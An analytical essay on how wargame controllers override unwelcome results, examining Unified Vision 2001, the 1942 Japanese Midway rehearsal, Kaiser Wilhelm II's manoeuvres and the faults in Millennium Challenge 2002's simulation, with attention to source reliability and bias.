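US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters responsible for getting the armed services to fight together, ran an experiment called Unified Vision in May 2001. The experiment tested "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly by attacking whatever holds an enemy's war effort together. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Quest for Jointness* (2001) describes three weeks of computer simulation between teams of active and retired senior officers. Charles Wilhelm, a retired Marine general, commanded Blue. His staff spent the first week studying the enemy as a set of connected systems (an "operational net assessment"), the second planning and the third fighting.

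According to War on the Rocks, a US website on defence and foreign policy, Van Riper played Red, a landlocked regional power. At a crucial point in the game, the control cell told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, though Blue had never located them.

To destroy a buried missile, an attacker normally has to find it, hit the right spot and get through whatever lies on top. Each step can fail, and Blue had not completed the first. Even if Blue had known where to look, it would have needed a 97% chance of destroying each missile to have an even chance of destroying all 21, assuming the attacks succeeded or failed independently. A single discovery, such as a captured map, could have exposed every site at once and made destroying them all much more likely, but Blue had made no such discovery.

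The controllers may have assumed that American sensors would be able to find buried missiles by the time the concept came into use, which is a legitimate assumption to explore. But Blue was supposed to learn from the net assessment what mattered to the enemy and how to attack it, so the ruling gave Blue part of what the concept itself had to provide. A careful report could still have described how rapid decisive operations worked, with the stated condition that Blue could find and destroy every buried missile.

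*Honing One Vision Of Joint*, an account of the experiment from AFCEA, a US association for military communications and intelligence, doesn't mention the missiles. It focuses on the new type of headquarters Blue was testing. Colonel Stephen Runals, the chief of plans, said that officers looking at the same information at once could halve the time needed for decisions and preparation, but that the shared software was not good enough. These lessons mostly hold despite the missile ruling, because a staff can plan faster or slower whatever happens to Red's missiles, but the ruling weakens any claim that the concept would defeat a country like Red.

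Runals added that the experiment would count as a success even if later work showed the headquarters idea to be invalid. That is sensible, but it requires an experiment that can produce unfavorable results. In June 2001, a few weeks after Unified Vision, USJFCOM promised in its slides for industry, *Joint Concept Development and Experimentation* (2001), to base major decisions on "empirically derived results, not consensus".

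The experiment also had some influence on real planning. In *Pre-9-11 Exercise Forecasted First War of 21st Century* (Garamone, 2002), Dave Ozolek, one of the command's experimentation officials, claims that many participants were war planners a hundred days later, after the attacks of 11 September, and used their experience from the exercise. The scenario's enemy, a global terrorist group based in an unstable, landlocked state, was a good forecast, but that is not evidence that Blue could have found the missiles.

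The command's literature on Unified Vision may also have left out Red's objections. In a comment on Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), a blog post about the 2002 exercise, someone who identified as a former member of the command's experimentation staff said the literature had wrongly credited Van Riper with supportive remarks. A blog comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, readers of that literature would have learned about neither the missing search for the missiles nor the Red commander's doubts.

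### Why controllers do it

Much of the pressure to override results comes from the schedule. Rubel calls games that end on a fixed date "closed". Suppose a nine-day game has to cover a deployment, a landing and an advance inland, and on the eighth day Blue is still fighting on the beach. The director can drop the advance or declare the landing over. Most directors skip ahead to the advance, and Rubel says that few if any reports mention the distortion.

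Some designers try to avoid the jump by splitting the game into separate episodes, each with a starting position written in advance. This keeps the game on schedule, but an episode that opens with Blue's troops already ashore assumes a successful landing, which is a less visible form of override. Rubel adds that such games usually turn into discussions, with few real events to analyse.

Sponsors create a different kind of pressure. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014), Stephen Downes-Martin, a research professor at the Naval War College, describes how three "witches" interfere with a game: the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. Some sponsors arrive with an answer they want to promote. They may also need results quickly, because senior officers often hold a post for only a year or two and a sponsor may commission a game a few months before moving on.

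A failed concept would have come at an awkward time for Joint Forces Command. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Bush administration's 2002 budget had doubled annual funding for joint experiments to $100 million. Yet nearly four years of the programme had produced only three recommendations, and nobody had approved any of them, according to an audit covered in Government Executive's *Military experimentation effort slow to get off the ground* (2002). This doesn't show that anyone ordered the missile ruling to help the budget.

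Downes-Martin compares the position of such stakeholders with that of scientists who committed fraud. Research on scientific fraud found that in nearly all cases the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an individual experiment exactly. All three conditions can hold in an important wargame, though Downes-Martin does not conclude that sponsors are frauds. He argues that directors should keep sponsors away from the design partly for the sponsors' own protection, because otherwise nobody can be sure that they didn't manipulate the result.

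The people who interfere don't always gain from it either. Downes-Martin watched a senior leader and a member of the sponsor's staff force changes on a major game halfway through, over the director's objections. The game lost information that the sponsor badly needed, and nobody could properly compare the play before and after the change. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team of players redesigned the game during play and damaged the results for the four-star officer who had asked for them. Downes-Martin attributes this to rusty expertise and overconfidence. Senior people have often controlled events successfully, and they tend to overrate their control over events that involve a lot of chance.

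A live landing force, with its ships and aircraft, may be available for only a few days, which makes it hard to delay a landing. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval blog, notes that a real commander in Millennium Challenge 2002 would have held the Marines back until the defences were weak enough, but the exercise had to land them while they were available. The timetable was therefore partly responsible for their defeat, and the controllers ruled them ashore so that they could train. The blog adds that an early Red victory followed by a reset is fairly common in exercises, and that organisers may sometimes arrange one to keep Blue humble. The need for training is a good reason to let the Marines carry on, but it does not justify counting the landing as a success for the plan.

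### Is the umpire a player?

These pressures matter more if controllers are players as well as referees, as Downes-Martin argues in an earlier article, *Adjudication* (2013). He says that common adjudication methods become unreliable on new problems, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict, where people have little experience or data. They are also unreliable when a game explores a situation instead of teaching officers about a familiar one. He blames designers for assuming that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when he sees them as the dominant players, and for treating the players' decisions as the game's main output.

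An umpire can dominate a game through rulings that are each reasonable. Suppose Blue's plan needs four moves in a row to work, and nobody has data on any of them. A reasonable umpire could put the chance of each at anything from one third to two thirds. Even if Blue's players make exactly the same decisions, the plan works one time in 81 under a strict umpire who always chooses one third, and 16 times in 81, or about 20%, under a generous one who always chooses two thirds.

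Rigid adjudication seems to avoid this problem, because the umpire has no odds to choose. The designer who set the odds may have been biased, but couldn't have known months ahead who would be losing on the third day. A biased table can favour one side throughout, but the bias can't increase when that side starts to lose. Epstein's experiment with AI umpires is consistent with this, since their rulings varied much less when they started from a rulebook figure. Where good data exist and everyone has to accept what the rules produce, an adjudicator is close to a referee. Downes-Martin's argument still holds mainly because he applies it to new problems, for which good tables don't exist.

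Downes-Martin's claim that adjudicators are players also holds up because people can set rules aside. In the 2002 exercise, computer models calculated losses, but the control cell then decided which of them counted, so it could overrule even rigid adjudication. Written rules also can't cover every move, and Turnitsa concludes that human adjudicators are still necessary. A fairer version of the claim might be that adjudicators are players to the extent that they can choose a result after seeing who it hurts.

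Other wargamers think it is a mistake to focus on outcomes. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick et al., 2022) records a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who said that anyone focused on the adjudicated output and not on the players' decisions was watching "the wrong ball". If that is right, an override does limited harm, because Blue's reasons for sending an unguarded convoy are worth knowing whether or not the ambush counts.

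The same proceedings contain a case that goes against Pellegrino. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied the records of Cold War games in which senior American officials were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In one of the few exceptions, players acting as the Soviet Union had submitted an order for a pre-emptive nuclear strike as a contingency, and the game went nuclear before they had the chance to issue it. They said afterwards that with more time to talk they might not have used the weapons. An audience member objected that the control cell should have asked them, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. The archive therefore contains a decision to use nuclear weapons that the players arguably never made, so even an analyst who ignored outcomes and studied only decisions would get this case wrong.

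### When the unwelcome result is wrong

The best argument for overriding a result is that the game may be wrong, as it was when Rubel's computer model used an outdated figure for Blue's aircraft at night. A control cell that refused on principle to change the computer's results would have let the error stand. Rubel explains that such figures can linger because programmers usually reuse old code. He hated to think what decisions people might have based on the model in the meantime.

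However, the staff looked for the fault because Blue's air commanders kept complaining, and commanders whose aircraft do suspiciously well have less reason to complain. Suppose a model contains 20 errors of about the same size, ten that hurt Blue and ten that help it, so the game is roughly fair overall. Blue complains about the ten that hurt, and the staff check and fix every one. Each correction is right, but the game now favours Blue because the ten errors that help it remain. Honest controllers can therefore protect a conclusion without meaning to, unless they check the results everyone likes just as carefully.

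Controllers who restart a game for training value, for example by giving back the fuel so that the officers can practise, can still accept that Red won. Controllers protect a conclusion when they change the result because of what it implies about a plan, a concept or a weapon. They are unlikely to give that as their reason, so an outsider has to look at what they did.

| What to check | Correcting a fault | Restarting for training | Protecting a conclusion |
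|---|---|---|---|
| The stated reason | A specific fault, with evidence from outside the disputed result | People still need practice | Vague, or different each time |
| Size of the change | As much as the fault explains | Enough to resume the training | As much as the conclusion needs |
| If the other side had benefited | The same correction | The same restart | No override |
| The original result | Reported beside the corrected one | Explained in the debrief | Missing or played down |
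| How the report uses later play | As evidence, under the corrected model | As training, not as evidence | As evidence that the plan works |

The size of a change is often the easiest thing to check. Suppose Blue's 40 night sorties score 10 hits under the old hit rate of 25%, and trials of the new equipment support a rate of 60%. The correction adds 14 hits, for a total of 24. If the controllers award Blue 35, the other 11 need a separate explanation, even if the original complaint was sound.

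Controllers who restart an exercise for the sake of training should do so whichever side wins early, because if Blue wipes out Red on the first morning, the troops have as little left to practise against as they would after a Red victory. If controllers restart only when Blue loses, training is probably not their whole reason.

Counting how many overrides favour each side also helps. If honest corrections were equally likely to help either side, all ten corrections in a game would favour Blue only about once in a thousand games. But honest corrections may favour Blue more often, because Blue often has the newer equipment and old models tend to underrate it, as the night-time figure did. A lopsided count is therefore a reason to examine the individual rulings, but it doesn't prove bad faith by itself.

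The missile ruling in Unified Vision could have been an honest assumption about future sensors or a way to protect the concept. It doesn't look like the correction of a fault, because Blue had not found the missiles and no known account identifies an error that stopped it from finding them. It doesn't look much like a restart for training either. A dated list of assumptions from before the game would help show which explanation is right. If the list included Blue's ability to locate buried missiles, the controllers were applying a premise, and the fault lay in any report that presented the result as a finding. Protecting the concept would be the likelier explanation if the assumption first appeared when Red's missiles became a problem.

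Such documents can take a long time to come out. Van Riper wrote his list of objections to the 2002 exercise that August. A researcher who requested the list in 2013 wrote in The Spokesman-Review that the government took eleven years to release part of it.

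## The Midway war game and earlier overruled results

The most famous override in wargaming took place in early May 1942, though no official record of it survives. The Japanese navy was rehearsing its attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific, when an admiral reduced the damage that dice rolls had assigned to Japan's aircraft carriers. A month later, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers near the atoll, including the two that the dice rolls had sunk in the game.

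The evidence that an honest war game would have saved the Japanese fleet at Midway is weak, though the popular story treats the game as an ignored warning. According to *H-006-1*, an overview of the battle from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, but an umpire ruled it "impossible" and the Japanese losses were reversed. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute adds that the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors.

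### Four days aboard the *Yamato*

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, wanted to attack Midway to draw out and destroy the American carriers, which had been away from Pearl Harbor when his fleet raided it. His planners assumed that the US fleet would be in Pearl Harbor when the attack began and would need three days to reach Midway.

*Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016), a US Army staff college monograph, describes how the game worked. Japan was Blue and the United States was Red. Yamamoto's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, was chief umpire. Each staff worked separately and sent its messages by runner, to imitate the difficulty of coordinating widely scattered forces. Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who was to lead the carriers in battle, also led them in the game. Most players had barely had time to read the plan.

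While Nagumo's aircraft were away attacking Midway, Red sent land-based bombers from the atoll against his carriers. After a throw of the dice, an umpire, Lieutenant Commander Masatake Okumiya, ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which still sank *Kaga* but left *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* was back in the fleet when play moved on to an operation against New Caledonia and Fiji.

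### Where the story comes from

Nearly all of this comes from one book, *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*, which Okumiya wrote with Mitsuo Fuchida, the pilot who had led the attack on Pearl Harbor. Fuchida commanded *Akagi*'s air group in May 1942 and attended the game, but he is a poor witness. As the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) explains, he claimed that Japanese planes were on deck and minutes from launching when the American dive bombers arrived, but those planes were in their hangars according to official records. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender in 1945.

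The museum concludes that Fuchida's word is the only evidence for the override. This overlooks Okumiya, who, according to Hanson, made the ruling that Ugaki overturned. Okumiya was better placed than Fuchida to know what happened, though he also had more reason to resent it.

Ugaki's diary, which runs from October 1941 to August 1945, is the obvious source to check for the nine hits. Hanson cites it on the plan and on Ugaki's thoughts after the defeat, but for the hits he relies on Fuchida and Okumiya and on a modern history that cites them.

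| Detail | Source | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Nine hits cut to three | Fuchida and Okumiya | No independent account |
| *Kaga* restored for a later game | Fuchida and Okumiya | No independent account; Hanson once names *Akagi* instead |
| Red's carrier attack ruled "impossible" | Masataka Chihaya, who also translated Ugaki's diary | The passages usually quoted from Fuchida and Okumiya don't mention it |
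| A warning about enemy carriers on the flank | Fuchida and Okumiya; Ugaki's diary | Accounts differ on who raised it |

Hanson must have mentioned *Akagi* by mistake, because Ugaki's ruling had already left that ship afloat. Other versions change the story more. In one online post, which Galarneau (1991) answered in *Japanese Midway Wargame*, Red's carriers sank two ships and the Japanese player got them back by protesting about the rules. The Naval Institute's version also distorts the story, by making the umpires timid. In the original account, the umpire ruled against the fleet and a superior overruled him.

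### Nine hits or three

Ugaki's reduction was probably more realistic than the dice result. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers from high altitude without hitting a ship. Bombers at that height could not reliably hit a vessel manoeuvring at speed.

If the bombers dropped 60 bombs in both the game and the battle, nine hits would mean a hit rate of 15%, and the chance of all 60 missing at that rate is about one in 17,000. Three hits would mean a rate of 5%, and a chance of about one in 22. Bombs dropped together tend to miss together, so the real odds are less extreme, but even three hits look generous to Red.

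Ugaki didn't have that evidence in May. According to the Naval War College Museum, he doubted that the Americans would be so aggressive and was confident that the carriers could defend themselves. Neither belief was a reason to think the bombing table was wrong, so he seems to have reached a reasonable number for poor reasons.

A full check of the tables might also have helped Red. On 7 and 8 May, just after the game, American carrier aircraft sank the light carrier *Shoho* in the Coral Sea, and three bombs put the much larger *Shokaku* out of action for at least three months. Dive bombers were clearly far more dangerous to ships than high-level bombers. The Japanese staff met aboard *Yamato* again on 25 May and heard a detailed report on the battle, but Hanson finds no sign that they reconsidered the Midway plan as a result.

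The return of *Kaga* is harder to defend as a correction, since the ship had sunk under Ugaki's own revised figure. He may have wanted a full carrier force for the next operation, but no explanation survives. Fuchida and Okumiya also allege that Ugaki frequently set aside the umpires' rulings, so every operation, as far as the assault on Hawaii, went without difficulty. If that is true, the pattern is much stronger evidence that he was protecting the plan than the bombing decision is.

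### The attack ruled impossible

The other disputed ruling did more damage to the game. Red's carriers appeared earlier than expected, struck Nagumo's force from the flank and badly damaged his ships. An umpire declared the move impossible, repositioned the Red carriers and replayed the turn. The officer playing Red pleaded with him in tears, but the umpire refused to reconsider.

Nobody recorded the umpire's reasoning, but his ruling would follow from the planners' assumption that the American carriers would still be in Pearl Harbor. If so, he had turned Blue's guess about the enemy into a rule the enemy had to obey, and the game could no longer show what would happen if the guess was wrong. It was wrong, because the Americans had decoded Japanese radio messages and had their carriers waiting. Hanson says the staff should have tested the plan against the most dangerous thing the enemy could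 plausibly do, as US doctrine now requires, but he doesn't blame Yamamoto for failing to foresee that the carriers would be there.

Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully go further in *Shattered Sword*, their 2005 history of the battle, calling the game "four days of scripted silliness" and a mockery of staff work. The book also did much to discredit Fuchida; StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits it with showing that he fabricated much of his account. Parshall and Tully nevertheless cite Fuchida's book for the dice. On their reading, the popular lesson is mistaken because Ugaki could hardly have spoiled an honest test when the players were following a script from the start.

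Hanson largely agrees, but he looks for which parts of the game failed, using game element analysis, which checks each of ten parts of a wargame for known faults. The main fault he finds in the objectives is that Yamamoto apparently wanted the game only as a formality before the emperor approved the plan. The main fault he finds in the scenario is that Red could do only what suited Blue. Many participants had doubts but would not voice them. Nagumo, whom Yamamoto had criticised for lack of aggression after Pearl Harbor, said he would rather go to Midway and die than be called a coward.

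Hanson disagrees with Parshall and Tully about *Kaga*. They attribute the ship's return to the game to hubris, while he thinks a chief umpire was entitled to rule again on the bombing. He finds it unforgivable that the staff never worked out what to do if American aircraft or carriers appeared unexpectedly. Peter Perla had made much the same argument in *The Art of Wargaming*, which Galarneau quotes. Perla held that changing a few die rolls mattered less than ignoring the questions the game had raised.

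The staff did hear the most important question, which was what Nagumo would do if enemy carriers appeared on his flank during the attack on Midway. Fuchida and Okumiya write that someone asked this and that Ugaki urged more attention to the danger. This is fairly good evidence, because their book is otherwise hostile to Ugaki. In Hanson's version, Yamamoto asked the question, and Nagumo's air officer, Minoru Genda, replied with a motto that roughly means "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto was not satisfied and told Nagumo to hold back half of his level bombers, armed with torpedoes, in case the American carriers arrived early.

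Nagumo did not keep to that instruction in the battle. Hanson thinks that if Nagumo had, the Americans might have lost more carriers, but the Japanese would almost certainly have suffered heavy damage anyway. The warning had led to an order even though the game's result was overruled, but the fleet was still lost. In his diary after the defeat, Ugaki blamed conceit and a failure to study this kind of flank attack, which he said had worried him greatly.

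The same navy had recently run better games. In September 1941 it rehearsed the raid on Pearl Harbor with Red under Captain Kanji Ogawa, a former naval attaché in Washington. Ogawa's patrols found the attackers, and Red sank two Japanese carriers. The staff accepted the result and changed the plan to have the carriers approach from the north and make their final run at night. In February 1942 a proposed offensive towards India fared badly in a game, and the navy soon dropped the idea, although Ugaki had favoured it. Hanson attributes the change by May mainly to a culture of overconfidence after months of victories.

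### When the Kaiser played

In imperial Germany, everyone could see that the Kaiser had to win military exercises. The Press Association's 1902 telegram *Military Manoeuvres* describes 70,000 troops ending the autumn exercises with a battle in which Wilhelm II personally led a furious cavalry charge and outflanked and overwhelmed the "invaders".

The best account of how this worked behind the scenes comes from Helmuth von Moltke, nephew of the field marshal of the same name. In January 1905 the Kaiser wanted him to succeed Alfred von Schlieffen as chief of the general staff. Moltke first asked for a private interview, which he described in a letter three weeks later. His widow published the letter in Moltke (1922), *Erinnerungen*.

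Moltke told the Kaiser that the general staff's strategic war games regularly ended, after a few days of operations, with the Kaiser's side capturing enemy armies of 500,000 to 600,000 men. He said the staff could get such results only by badly distorting the conditions of war and making the Kaiser's opponent helpless. Moltke thought the effect on the officers was worse than the false picture of war. They had lost interest because nothing they did could change the ending, and it was becoming hard to find anyone willing to command against the Kaiser. They also reasoned that the Kaiser was too clever not to notice, so he must want it that way.

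The Kaiser replied that he had had no idea, and asked Moltke to tell Schlieffen to treat him no better than his opponent. According to Moltke, Schlieffen believed that an emperor who played had to win, because one of his generals could not be allowed to beat him. Moltke accepted this but concluded that the Kaiser should direct games and never lead a side.

They also discussed a recent exercise in which the Kaiser had dictated a corps commander's orders word for word. The Kaiser explained that the general had planned to retreat, which would have meant no fighting that day. Moltke suggested two better ways to get a battle. The Kaiser could have told the general he wanted one and let him decide how to bring it about, or he could have added something to the scenario that gave the general a reason not to retreat. Either would have kept the exercise on schedule and left the general a decision to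 make. A corps commander might get only three days of such practice in his whole time in the post.

Moltke comes across well in his own letter, and his widow published it after the war to defend his reputation. Still, he wrote it privately and asked the recipient to keep it hidden, and the telegram of 1902 fits his description of the manoeuvres.

The reform that followed was partial. In March 1905 the Kaiser overrode Schlieffen's resistance and had Moltke design that year's manoeuvres. Moltke became chief of the general staff in January 1906, and his widow writes that he had accepted on condition that the Kaiser would not interfere personally in military command. She claims that the Kaiser restrained himself for eight years. But *The German Manoeuvres* (1908), a brief telegram from Berlin printed in the Taranaki Herald that September, reported that he had led first the Reds and then the Blues,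 and that his side always won. The Kaiser was plainly still leading sides, though the report doesn't prove that anyone fixed the results.

### Judging a game by the war that followed

Halstead, in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, warns against concluding from Germany's defeat in the First World War that these games were a cause of it. In 1905 Schlieffen tested a great sweep through Belgium several times against his best staff officers, but as a plan for a war against France alone. Moltke used the sweep in 1914 in a war against both France and Russia. The sweep's failure in 1914 is therefore poor evidence about the earlier game, even though Schlieffen may have left out the French response that he considered most dangerous.

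Successful predictions can mislead in the same way. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* credits a 1905 British game with anticipating the German invasion of Belgium. Halstead points out that the designers had written the invasion into the scenario. They also assumed that Germany would invade months into the war with only about seven corps, and British planners took years to abandon those assumptions.

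The rehearsals for Pearl Harbor show that even a well-run game can be wrong about important facts. Under the revised plan, Blue sank or badly damaged three American carriers in port and lost one of its own. In the actual raid, no American carriers were in port, and no Japanese ship suffered damage. Neither the game nor the plan covered the possibility that the carriers would be absent.

Yamamoto had planned to use six carriers at Midway, but only four sailed, so the battle differed from the game. Even with all six, one defeat would be limited evidence about the plan. Suppose an observer thinks a plan is equally likely to have a 70% or a 30% chance of success. After a defeat, the observer should raise the probability that the plan is the weaker one from 50% to 70%. The defeat is therefore useful evidence about the plan, but it is hardly evidence about whether a particular ruling was honest.

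A battle can be decisive about narrower claims. On 4 June the American carriers attacked from roughly where Red had placed them, which is enough to refute the claim that they couldn't. The B-17s' failure only makes nine hits look very unlikely, because hit rates vary. The battle can't settle whether Yamamoto would have changed his plan if the umpire had let Red's attack stand. His staff had changed the Pearl Harbor plan after a bad result, but in May 1942, with the flank attack in mind, he gave Nagumo a verbal order and left the plan unchanged.

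## Millennium Challenge 2002: the attack and the faults in the simulation

Millennium Challenge 2002 is much better documented than the Midway game. The generals who ran it took questions from reporters, the Navy reconstructed its own part, and Van Riper wrote down his objections before the exercise ended. On the fourth day, his Red force launched a surprise attack on a simulated American fleet and, by most accounts, sank 16 or 19 ships. The control cell then put most of them back into play.

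Whether that was fair depends partly on why the ships sank. Several faults in the simulation helped Red and probably made its victory bigger. But Red's plan did not depend on them, and they don't explain why Blue's staff failed to see the attack coming.

### The design of the exercise

Congress ordered Joint Forces Command to run an experiment that combined live forces with simulation. It lasted from 24 July to 15 August 2002, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at nine live training sites and 17 simulation sites, according to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officials. The Air Force and the Navy ran their own experiments within the larger experiment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* covers the Air Force's, and *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet Final Reconstruction and Analysis Report* (Gallup, Schacher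 and Jensen, 2003) covers the Navy's.

The main purpose of the exercise was to assess whether a joint force could carry out rapid decisive operations within the decade, according to the summary of the command's final report at the Hoover Institution. Unified Vision had tested the same concept a year earlier. At a Pentagon briefing that September, General William Kernan, who headed the command, listed 11 major concepts, 27 joint initiatives, 46 initiatives from the individual services and 22 "war-fighting challenges" that the exercise also had to assess (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He called the exercise "an experiment in experimenting".

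The command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, but not rejecting it. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, nevertheless told reporters that he wanted concepts to fail and worked hard to make them fail. Before the exercise began, Kernan had publicly promised free play and said that Red could win.

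The scenario was set in 2007. Red was a country on an important waterway, with a weak government and a rogue general who controlled much of its territory. The general had seized islands from a neighbour and interrupted oil shipments. Van Riper played the general, with a team of 90. Kernan had picked Van Riper partly because he thought him a "devious sort of guy".

Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell commanded Blue with a team of 350. His headquarters, III Corps, was a late replacement for XVIII Airborne Corps, which left for Afghanistan in June after the command had spent 18 months preparing it. Bell's officers had less than two weeks to learn the new tools.

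The military ranges of the American Southwest stood in for Red's territory, and the sea off southern California for the waterway. San Clemente, Santa Catalina and two other Californian islands represented the islands Red had seized. In the scenario, Blue had two carrier groups and two amphibious groups, but the carriers were simulated. The only live naval forces Gallup and colleagues list are a command ship, one amphibious assault ship, two destroyers, two submarines, two experimental high-speed vessels and some aircraft.

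That software was a federation of 42 simulation programs, which the services had written separately for their own purposes and which worked together by passing messages. If a Navy program moved a ship or fired a missile, the other programs had to put the same object in the same place and treat it in the same way. The Navy's experiment also used a separate simulation from the joint one, so the two had to keep exchanging information. Kernan worried that the system might crash. It kept running, but several of the faults that affected the battle arose in the connections between the programs, or between the programs and the live forces.

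### Red's attack

Blue sent its first formal demand on the afternoon of 23 July, before the exercise had officially begun, and Red replied the next day. On 25 July Blue and its regional partners issued a declaration giving the general played by Van Riper eight conditions to meet by 10 a.m., US Eastern time, on 27 July. According to Zenko, the last condition was surrender, and Blue issued the ultimatum because the exercise had to include a landing by force. Red's leaders could not accept it.

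Van Riper assumed Blue would attack when the deadline expired. He also expected war because the US government had recently announced a policy of pre-emption, Blue had moved large forces into the Gulf, and Red had twice tried and failed to open talks. He therefore decided to strike first.

On 26 July Red rehearsed the air part of the attack, using about two thirds of the planned aircraft and keeping them over land. Blue did not react. Early the next morning, a second group of Blue amphibious ships passed through the strait, and Van Riper attacked.

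Blue was very good at intercepting electronic messages, so Red sent its most sensitive ones by courier and reserved its electronic links for urgent tactical messages and routine administration. Van Riper gave his commanders general orders and left the details to them, relying on officers who, in the scenario, had known each other for years. At airfields, control towers used flashing lights instead of radio to direct aircraft preparing for take-off. According to Van Riper's report, Blue's database on Red described these habits. Blue still expected that once it had bombed Red's normal links, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept.

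The attack combined missiles fired from land, from commercial ships and from aircraft flying low in radio silence. Speedboats full of explosives attacked at the same time. The aim was to overwhelm Aegis, the radar and missile system that American warships use to track and shoot down incoming weapons.

An example with invented numbers shows why the timing mattered. If a missile flies 18 kilometres a minute, a land launcher 54 kilometres from the target should fire three minutes before the agreed impact time, a merchant ship 36 kilometres away two minutes before, and an aircraft 18 kilometres away one minute before. The missiles then arrive together, and the crews need only a plan and accurate watches. Defenders who can shoot down 15 missiles a minute can stop 60 that arrive evenly over four minutes, but 45 get through if all 60 arrive within one minute.

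"The whole thing was over in five, maybe ten minutes," Van Riper told Zenko. Later accounts usually give the time as ten minutes, including the one the National Security Archive (2024) published with his declassified report.

The speedboats, the most famous part of the attack, seem to have mattered little. In his own report, Van Riper lists small boats with fishing vessels, pirates, mini-submarines and captured freighters, and concludes that all had "minimal effects". A reporter at the September briefing quoted him as blaming most of Blue's naval losses on cruise missiles. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that speedboats can defeat a carrier group.

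### Sixteen ships or nineteen

Zenko and Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, both report that Red sank 19 ships. Zenko's total includes the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Other popular accounts give 16: one carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships.

Van Riper's report contains a table of the ships Red hit, but the government blacked out the total and some of the details before releasing the report in 2024. The table therefore cannot confirm a count of either 16 or 19 ships. The legible entries show that Red hit a carrier, cruisers, amphibious ships and supply ships, along with smaller vessels such as a minehunter.

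The table casts doubt on the figure of ten cruisers. Its rows seem to be in alphabetical order by the Navy's ship-type codes, which puts all the cruisers together, and there appear to be only three. Whoever first wrote "ten cruisers" may have included destroyers and other escorts. The text beside the table also mentions four amphibious ships, not five.

The table helps explain why the totals differ. It separates ships that Red destroyed from ships it put "out of action", which were still afloat but could no longer fight. Counting only the destroyed ships gives a lower total than counting both groups, and leaving out supply ships and minehunters lowers it further. The table also shows a retired naval officer's judgment beside the control cell's ruling, which accepted only four ships as destroyed.

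The Navy's reconstruction differs from the other accounts. For the main attack, the timeline in Gallup and colleagues records only that Red "hit" the groups around the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* and the amphibious ship *Tarawa*. It lists eight sinkings over the whole experiment, none of them a carrier, a cruiser or an amphibious ship. The timeline probably follows the control cell's rulings, so it is weak evidence of what the missiles did before anyone intervened.

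### Faults that helped Red

The best-known fault was the position of the ships. Commercial traffic off California confines naval training to fixed lanes, and the live amphibious ships had to stay inside them. Kernan told reporters that the software then moved the simulated ships to match the live ones, which put them within sight of Red's shore, when the Navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. "Didn't even think about it," he said of the decision to use the lanes. Nobody noticed the result until the ships appeared off the coast, and Red attacked at about that time. The Navy complained bitterly that it never fought that way.

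A ship farther from the coast has more time to respond to missiles launched from there. A missile travelling at 18 kilometres a minute takes five minutes to reach a ship 90 kilometres out, but only one minute to reach a ship at 18 kilometres. A distant ship is also harder to find and may be out of range of some of the enemy's weapons.

Still, this explains only part of the defeat. Blue had to reopen a narrow waterway, so it couldn't have stayed out of range for long. One of the Navy's stated aims was to practise against coastal missiles, mines and submarines in difficult coastal waters. When a reporter asked whether the exercise had tested exactly this kind of fighting, Cash didn't think that was a fair description and pointed to the modelling faults, but he also asked why Blue's staff had not anticipated any of it.

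The controllers had also moved Blue's fleet into the Gulf before play began. Van Riper had wanted to lay mines and fire on American ships from unmarked merchant vessels during the 17 days before the start, but the control cell refused. Blue therefore took no losses on the way in, but it began the exercise with ships already within Red's reach.

The ships' self-defence systems were another problem. The Navy's combat model assumed a conventional war on the open sea, where anything approaching a warship is probably hostile, but the exercise put civilian ships and aircraft in the same waters as the warships. When the operators switched the model on, the warships began shooting at the civilian traffic, so the operators had to turn off the self-defence part of the model. Kernan thought this might explain the losses to cruise missiles but admitted he hadn't yet studied the question.

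Another fault was discovered only after the attack. Because of how the programs were connected, Blue's defensive missiles could not shoot down missiles launched by Red's aircraft. If Blue could track such a missile but not hit it, the result would look to the players like a failure of Aegis, even though the simulation had made interception impossible.

People made mistakes too. Gallup and colleagues complain that the joint experiment expected simulation operators to fight their ships as if in real combat, so a ship could sink because its operator used poor tactics, even if Blue's plan and command system were sound. They don't say how many of the losses on 27 July happened this way.

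### Faults that helped Blue

The simulation also had a fault that favoured Blue. According to Van Riper's report, Blue's ships fired 117 missiles of types designed to stop ballistic missiles during the exercise. The Pentagon had cancelled one of these types, and the first 50 missiles of another were not due until 2008, a year after the scenario was set. Even if those 50 had arrived early, Blue fired 67 more missiles than it could have had. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's apparent success in missile defence.

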